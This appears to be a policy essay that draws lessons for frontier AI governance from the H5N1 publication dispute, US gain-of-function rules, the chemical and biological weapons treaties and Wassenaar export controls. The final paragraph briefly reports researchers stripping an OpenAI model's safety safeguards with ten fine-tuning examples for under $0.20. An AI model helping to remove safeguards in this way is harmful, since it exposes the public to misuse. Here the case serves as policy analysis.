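In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use to estimate how a virus would spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts, advised leaving out the details that would let someone else make the virus. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it in December and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

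The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, and expected the results to help health officials recognise threatening strains in nature. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it. The health secretary accepted the majority's advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

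Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that the board reversed itself because it had come to understand the work's value for public health. The researchers had also clarified their results. A practical problem pushed the board toward publication too. Its first recommendation made sense only if health officials could still see the missing details, and CTV News reported that American export-control laws would have made it impossible to share them. One member said the board would have preferred to keep to its original advice. Another, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the new result. NIH had an interest in the outcome because it had funded both experiments and ran the board.

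A similar problem could arise with a dangerous AI model if a government wanted to share it with hospitals and software makers but not with the public. Developers can already limit who uses a model by selling access online, but once they publish its weights, anyone can get them, just as anyone can read a published paper. A government that wants something in between needs to settle before an emergency who may receive the model and under what law.

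The board also thought it had been consulted too late, and wrote that officials should identify risky research early rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. The same criticism applies to AI safety frameworks whose main checkpoint is the model's release.

### Why private work escaped

The government moved its checks to an earlier stage. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to pause such work voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals case by case.

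President Trump ordered a stricter approach to biological research on 5 May 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) criticized earlier policies for inadequate enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order came one day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. Officials took more than 14 months to do so. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

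The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify, and an independent body reviews the doubtful cases. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

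The policy covers some privately funded work. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for risky projects funded by others and report them every year. A company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require further legislation. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) wrote that an interagency group still planned to explore regulating private work.

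The gap exists because a funder can attach conditions to its money, but a government needs a law to regulate people who don't take that money. The United States has such a law for anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens, including private laboratories. But a list can miss new work. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. An American drug company paid for the project, and the US rules on risky research did not cover it.

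Funding conditions would be even weaker for frontier AI, because the leading developers pay for their own research. Government contracts could still improve on ordinary procurement rules by borrowing from the US policy, which covers a whole university if it receives any federal money. A contract could require a developer to follow safety rules for all its models, including those the government does not buy. Developers could turn down these contracts, so they cannot replace a statute.

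Another gap is that the policy doesn't cover the AI models used to design biological agents. It generally allows purely computational research, even when that research designs new agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes making the agent, which is a reasonable line for a funder of laboratories to draw. The White House science office has to convene a group to monitor this kind of computational research.

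### How the chemical industry helped to write a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires countries to destroy any they have. Governments negotiated it in Geneva, but they needed the chemical industry's help because ordinary factories make many of the ingredients. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban.

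Chemical companies had good reasons to cooperate on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s with the help of Western suppliers, which embarrassed the industry, and companies preferred one set of rules to a growing number of national export controls. They also wanted to protect trade secrets, and the final text limits what inspectors may see and requires them to keep it confidential. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1997, the main American trade association lobbied for it, partly because members would restrict chemical trade with countries that stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26.

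The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and civilian use:

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants report more than 1 tonne a year; inspections above 10 tonnes |
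| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics and pesticides | Plants report more than 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |

Suppose a factory makes 250 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics. It reports this to its government, which sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW may inspect the factory but must give at least five days' notice. Its inspectors have up to 24 hours to check that the factory's activities match the declaration and that it isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

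A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council, 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. No country has requested one. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also demand an inspection in return. Governments have found it easier to ask questions privately or to publish their suspicions.

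The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all the weapons that members declared. Its failures have mostly involved undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN and OPCW investigators concluded that it used sarin in 2017. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The following year, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in an attack in England that Britain blamed on Russia. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list of chemicals, only after that attack.

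Al Ramiah and colleagues see the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling ingredients, comparing chips to the chemicals that go into weapons. They would let an international body conduct challenge inspections of data centres. But they say the OPCW's methods make secret programmes difficult to hide, which is hard to reconcile with Syria. If governments are reluctant to accuse one another over nerve gas, they will probably hesitate over data centres too. Routine inspections at randomly chosen sites would be more dependable, because no government would have to accuse another first.

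The chemical industry's cooperation would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. Chemical companies gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell, because the treaty banned weapons, not commercial products such as plastics. An inspector of AI systems, by contrast, might conclude that a developer's most valuable product is too dangerous to release. However, some developers have already agreed to admit outside evaluators, and the trial inspections would be easy to copy. A developer and a few governments could test a procedure in one data centre and learn which trade secrets it exposes before anyone negotiates a treaty.

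### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no organisation to check compliance. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but a veto can stop it from acting. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia officially acknowledged the leak only in 1992.

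From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would expose defence research and commercial secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry had also objected to routine visits, whereas the chemical industry had helped design the inspections it faces under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

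Biology was harder to inspect than chemistry, so industry support alone may not explain the different outcomes. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of ingredients, while someone can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. The American objection about catching cheaters was therefore partly right, though declarations and visits might have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

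Large AI training runs need bulky inputs, as chemical weapons production does, but a finished model is easy to copy, like a biological agent. An inspection system modelled on the chemical weapons treaty could therefore cover training much better than use.

### Export lists and copied software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. Experts from member governments propose changes to the common lists of controlled goods, and members adopt a change at their annual meeting only if none of them objects.

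Each government then has to write the change into its own law. It also decides whether to license a particular sale, and the other members cannot overrule it. Members tell one another about sensitive sales and refused licences, so a government can learn that an ally has already turned a buyer down. Under the group's Cold War predecessor, one member could block another's exports to communist countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues present the looser arrangement as a starting point for AI chips while a treaty is out of reach, but they cite scholars who doubt that it has noticeably reduced arms sales.

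A dispute over hacking tools shows how slowly the arrangement can work for software. In December 2013 members agreed to control technology for "intrusion software", hoping to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The US Commerce Department proposed a matching rule in 2015. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered the information they exchange across borders to fix software flaws. The department withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to change the text, which they did in 2017. The department published its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

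The need for consensus explains only part of that delay. Members reached the first agreement without consulting enough people who understood the technology, and the United States took almost four more years after the text was fixed. Expert comments improved the rule, but officials would have saved time by asking for them before 2013.

Consensus has become a more serious obstacle since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block additions to the lists. So in 2024 Britain, France, Canada and the United States adopted similar national controls on quantum computers without waiting for the group. An AI body that included both the United States and China would have the same problem if each could veto a new test or threshold. It could avoid some delay by letting experts update technical tests by majority vote, while governments kept a veto over new legal duties.

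Faster decisions would not solve the problem of published software. The Wassenaar lists, American export rules and China's draft controls on AI generally exempt software already in the public domain. A developer may therefore need permission to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

Gomes argues that controls on access also do not cover what people do to a model afterwards. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used the company's own online service, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent this. But OpenAI could at least change that service or close an account, which is impossible with published weights.
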